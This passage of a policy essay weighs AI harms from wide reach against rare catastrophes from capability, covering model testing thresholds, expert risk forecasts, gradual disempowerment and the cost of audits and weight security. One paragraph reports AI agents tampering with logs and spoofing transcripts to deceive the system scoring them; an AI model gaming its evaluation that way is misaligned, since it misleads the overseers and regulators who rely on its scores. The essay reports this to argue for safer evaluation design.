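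Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders who could use it. The first organisations to get Mythos Preview were mostly large companies with good security teams, while small hospitals had to wait for their suppliers to send patches. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced tools. If a capability trigger made developers so cautious that they kept restricting access long after open models had caught up, attackers would have good tools and many defenders would not. So a law should probably require developers to review their restrictions every few months.

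The restricted release gave partners more than five months to search their software before a comparable open model appeared. At least some of them used the time well; Mozilla made 271 repairs. A regulator that judged the policy only by recorded harm would see few attacks and might conclude that the restriction had been unnecessary.

A capability trigger also needs tests that regulators can trust, and both cases give reasons for doubt. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 11 to 60 per cent. If the true rate is 30 per cent and a regulator applies the law only to models that succeed at least once in five attempts, the model would fall outside the law by chance about one time in six. With ten attempts, this would happen about one time in 35.

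The result also depends on how much computing the tester uses. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who allowed only 10 million tokens might have placed the same model below the threshold. A law would therefore need to specify how many tokens testers must allow, and raise that number as computing becomes cheaper for attackers.

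The agents at OpenAI exposed a more basic weakness by trying to deceive the system that scored them. According to Greenblatt, they tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A company that reported ExploitGym scores from such a run could unintentionally mislead a regulator. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the scoring system and the logs on separate computers and by having an outsider repeat the most important tests.

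Even with careful tests, some models will score near the threshold. Wrongly exempting one is especially serious if its developer plans an open release, because the developer may publish the weights before anyone repeats the test.

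## Weighing many small harms against rare large ones

A chatbot with a billion users and a hacking model with fifty customers do harm in such different ways that recorded damage is a poor basis for comparing them. An alternative is to estimate how much harm each would do in an average year:

- Harm from reach = number of users × attributable harms per user per year × severity of each harm
- Harm from capability = probability of a disaster in a given year × severity of the disaster

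### The break-even probability

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and causes one additional death per million users each year, for a total of 1,000. A powerful model with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people would also cause 1,000 deaths a year on average. If the disaster is likelier than that, the powerful model does more harm than the chatbot on this measure.

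These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal when they do:

| What changes | Deaths a year from reach | Deaths in the disaster | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million users | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| Ten deaths per million users | 10,000 | 1 million | 1% |
| One death per ten million users | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% |
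| A larger disaster | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| A smaller disaster | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Ten deaths per million users and a smaller disaster | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| One death per ten million users and a larger disaster | 100 | 10 million | 0.001% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000. The number of users is the only input anyone can count, and it can't rise tenfold from a billion because there are fewer than ten billion people. The result therefore depends mostly on the attributable death rate and on the probability and size of the disaster, which are much harder to estimate.

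### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put it at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median estimates were 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100.

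Ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, so even a 0.08 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing that many by the end of 2030 means about 150,000 expected deaths a year until then. To match that, a chatbot with a billion users would have to cause 150 deaths per million users a year, which is more than the entire suicide rate assumed in the calculations about GPT-4o. Anyone who accepts these forecasts and simply adds up expected deaths will conclude that catastrophe matters far more than bad advice.

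But the forecasts cover AI as a whole, not just powerful models with few users. The same survey asked about smaller events that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and the median expert gave a 62 per cent probability of one by 2050. Forecasters named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure among the most likely causes. Such errors could come from an ordinary model that many organisations have installed. An event that kills 50 people would also be small compared with the harm from the chatbot in the example, which causes 50 deaths every 18 days.

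*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities for a less extreme outcome. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds so that participants could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. If companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that period. That is about 4.7 per cent a year, 47 times the break-even figure for a disaster that kills a million people.

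However, the survey also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent a year. The experts' estimate of 4.7 per cent is below that, so the chatbot's harms would outweigh the risk from capability. Whether the estimate supports this conclusion or the opposite one depends on which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

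The ranking of risks is also unclear. False or misleading information, whose harm depends largely on how many people it reaches, had an average severity of 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. But each step on that scale covers far more harm than the one before. One to 99 casualties count as "substantial", while more than a million deaths count as "catastrophic". Averaging the five steps therefore obscures most of the difference at the top, where false information had an estimated 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

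There are good reasons to doubt all these probabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than other experts do, and each person rated only risks in their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that expert surveys are also sensitive to wording. Nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of AI that matches humans at everything.

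Estimates of expected deaths also depend on which average is used. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The calculation should use the mean if every expert deserves equal weight, but a few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot.

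Past accuracy doesn't show whose forecasts of long-term risks to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and the experts had given 24.6 per cent. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest.

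Capability can also cause many small harms. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median expert in the 2026 survey expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At $10 million per death, the $24 billion difference is equivalent to 2,400 deaths a year, more than twice the harm from the chatbot in the example.

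### What is known about harm per user

Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths chatbots cause per million users. The evidence on psychosis involving chatbots, which is easier to study, is also thin. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a large US medical centre for patients whose psychotic symptoms involved a chatbot. They describe earlier evidence as mainly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, plus one analysis from Denmark. Medical records can show how often clinicians notice a chatbot's involvement, but not how many patients would have become ill anyway.

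News reports are even less suitable for estimating a rate. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* covers 71 articles published since November 2022 and finds 36 separate cases, few of them verified by clinicians. Almost any rate could produce that number, since most deaths never make the news.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality was the most common, but it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, much as participants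 in experiments preferred flattery.

If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a day and just under one in a thousand is risky, that would mean nearly 100,000 risky conversations. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found some users who acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or who regretted sending a message it had written, but transcripts usually don't show what the user did next.

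A randomised trial can show how a chatbot affects its users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which some participants talked to Replika, a companion app, and others did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. It reports that using Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games, and that the word games were more habit-forming.

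This is mildly reassuring about typical users. But a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it provides almost no evidence about a harm that affects one person in a million. Three weeks may also be too short, because *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, without any single moment when the danger becomes obvious.

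A better study would offer a chatbot to a random half of a large group of people who don't yet use one, then track everyone's health records for at least a year. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people are normally hospitalised with a first psychotic episode each year. Detecting a 20 per cent rise would take about 1.4 million people in each half, even if everyone offered the chatbot used it and nobody in the other half did. No such study appears to exist, though a health service or a large AI company could run one.

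### What the sum leaves out

Even with perfect estimates, two risks with the same expected number of deaths might deserve different treatment, partly because a society can correct some mistakes and not others. If a legislator waits a year for better evidence about a chatbot, a thousand people may die, but the legislator can then act on the evidence. Waiting a year with a 0.1 per cent risk of a disaster causes the same number of deaths on average, but if the disaster destroys the institutions that would respond to it, nobody can correct the mistake. This argument supports extra caution about extinction or permanent collapse. It applies less to a cyberattack that causes a three-day blackout, however expensive.

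Philosophers also disagree about whether many small losses add up to a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. Alastair Norcross (1997) takes the opposite view in an article comparing headaches with human lives. He argues that people already let enough small benefits outweigh a life when they accept a few more road deaths in return for faster journeys.

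If each of a billion users wastes one hour a year on bad advice, the total is about 114,000 years, or more than 1,400 lifetimes of 80 years. On Norcross's view, that could be as bad as 1,400 deaths, but on Scanlon's it could not outweigh even one. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defends a middle position, on which smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough relative to it. Many broken legs might then outweigh a death, but no number of wasted hours could.

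This dispute doesn't affect the thousand deaths in the break-even calculation, because each person who dies loses as much as a victim of a disaster, even though the risk to each user is small. It does matter for harms that stay small for everyone affected, such as becoming slightly less willing to apologise. Small effects can also combine into one large event. If a chatbot's slant decides a close election, the wrong government takes office, and that is a serious harm however slightly each voter's opinion changed.

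Who bears the risk also matters. Each user of the chatbot has a one in a million chance of dying because of it each year, while the disaster gives the average person in the world a chance of about one in 8 million. The chatbot is therefore more dangerous to each person exposed to it, but adults chose to use it and get something in return, whereas most potential victims of a stolen hacking model never chose that risk.

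Another common argument is that harms already happening should come before harms that experts dispute. Röttger and colleagues consider harm from biased answers almost certain. But the size of a harm can be unknown even when its existence is certain, and the number of deaths attributable to chatbots is disputed too. A better reason to start with present harms is that a large study could measure them within a few years, while nobody can run a trial to find the yearly probability of an unprecedented disaster.

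Benefits also grow with reach, and a law can unintentionally destroy them. Suppose the chatbot with a billion users causes 1,000 deaths a year but prevents 3,000, for example by persuading people to see a doctor, for a net gain of 2,000 lives. A safety rule that halved the deaths it causes would raise the net gain to 2,500 if everyone kept using it, but the rule might make the chatbot so cautious that some people leave. If a tenth of users leave, the chatbot prevents 2,700 deaths and causes 450, for a net gain of 2,250. If a fifth leave, it prevents 2,400 and causes 400, so the net gain is the same as without the rule. The benefits don't make the thousand deaths acceptable when a company could cheaply prevent them, but regulators need to track what happens to the people who leave.

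### Whether reach can cause a catastrophe

The calculation treats reach as a source of many separate harms and capability as the source of disasters. Röttger and colleagues support this division, saying that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, though they leave out models used in critical settings. Two theories of how AI could ruin a civilisation without a sudden takeover conflict with this division.

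In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined catastrophe in a way that excludes the accumulative type, since he does not count "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh replies that climate change also results from many individually harmless emissions.

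In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't cooperate because nobody believes them. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that those societies were far less interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world.

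In the example, widely used systems weaken society and an attack that requires advanced capability triggers the collapse, so the two risks multiply. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 2 per cent, and 5 per cent of such attacks would turn into a disaster that kills a million people. The yearly chance of disaster is then 0.1 per cent. If dependence on AI and distrust of the news raise the 5 per cent to 10, the chance of disaster doubles, which adds another 1,000 expected deaths a year. Neither the formula for reach nor a capability test would count these deaths, because no user died from bad advice and the attacking model is no better than before.

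*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence without any AI attack. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on people. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to produce what people want. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to those that don't. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to voters. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

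The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, objects that shareholders would still receive the profits from AI, which governments could tax. It also argues that the most convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in control, which would be a different disaster for everyone else. Its last objection is that the slow pace would give society time to understand the problem and respond. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies that replace workers gain money they can spend on influencing laws and public opinion, so society's power to respond may decline as the need for it grows.

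Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or trust may organise, protest and demand new laws, and both theories leave out this conflict. The criticism makes a quiet slide into catastrophe less plausible, but Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval.

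Neither theory shows that an ordinary chatbot could cause a catastrophe just by having more users. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace most human workers, and the accumulative scenario ends with a powerful attack. But wide use can make society less able to survive a shock, so Röttger and colleagues' claim would be wrong if it meant that wide use adds nothing to catastrophic risk.

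The number of direct users is a poor measure of this danger. A company whose AI agents do all the work under three human managers has only three users, and would have fewer if it dismissed a manager. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of preventing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Those are matters for labour, tax and welfare policy more than for a developer's safety duties.

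### How much harm a duty prevents

As with the thresholds for companion apps, a legislator should ultimately judge a duty by how much harm it prevents for what it costs, rather than by the total harm, because a law can't remove all of that harm. A very large risk doesn't justify an expensive duty if no available measure would reduce it, whereas a modest risk may be cheap to halve.

Two duties from the cases in earlier sections can serve as an example. An audit of a chatbot's advice would test every update for flattery, wrong medical information and poor handling of people in crisis, and make the company correct what it finds. Securing a frontier model would protect its weights from theft. All the figures are invented:

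| | Audit of a chatbot with a billion users | Securing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the duty | 1,000 deaths a year | 0.1% yearly chance that theft leads to a million deaths |
| Share of the harm that the duty prevents | 10% | 30% |
| Average deaths prevented per year | 100 | 300 |
| Yearly cost | $20 million | $500 million |
| Cost per death prevented | $200,000 | $1.7 million |

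The two risks are equal in total, but security prevents three times as many deaths, while the audit costs far less per death prevented. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, both duties are well worth their cost, so a legislator should require both. Which kind of harm is larger would matter only if the two duties had to share one budget.

The results are as uncertain as the inputs. If the chance of a disaster is 0.01 per cent a year, security costs $17 million per death prevented and is no longer worth it. If the chatbot causes only one death per ten million users, the audit costs $2 million per death prevented, which is still worth it.

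Of the two duties, only the audit becomes more valuable as the number of users grows. With these figures, each user adds $1 a year to its value, so an audit that costs $20 million pays for itself at 20 million users. For the developer with thirty client organisations, the audit would prevent almost no harm. Securing that developer's model would be worth no more if it had a billion users, because someone can steal it without being a customer. The value of security depends on how much more capable the model is than the best one anyone can download, and falls to almost nothing once an equally capable open model exists.

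The weakest figures in the example are the shares of harm prevented. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes the effectiveness of such measures as underexplored. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts which measures would work, but they did ask how the risks would change if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Assuming such efforts, the experts' average estimate of the probability that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years fell by about 10 percentage points, to 12 per cent.

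If each catastrophe killed a million people, such a reduction would save 20,000 lives a year, worth $200 billion. If each catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the reduction would be worth $2 billion a year. Either amount would justify spending a lot on security. But the experts may have had different precautions in mind, and nobody asked them how much of the reduction would come from protecting weights.

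The evidence that audits would find faults is stronger than the evidence that they would save lives. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response to suicide risk. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o suggests that developers can improve such answers, but no study has established how many deaths better answers prevent. An audit also has to test the product people use, because an app may add instructions and filters that make its answers differ from those given through an application programming interface (API). Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared answers from apps and APIs in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*.

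One duty can also reduce several harms at once. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it may reduce all three. Counting its effect on only one of them would undervalue it. Developers are likely to undervalue it too, because they pay for it while most of the people it protects are users and the general public.

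Better data on attributable harm would help most in deciding how many users a model should have before an audit is required. The audit in the example is worth requiring from 20 million users if there is one attributable death per million users a year, but only from 200 million if there is one per ten million. A chatbot with a billion users would need the audit at either rate, so a legislator could require it there first and use the results to decide whether to extend it to smaller ones.
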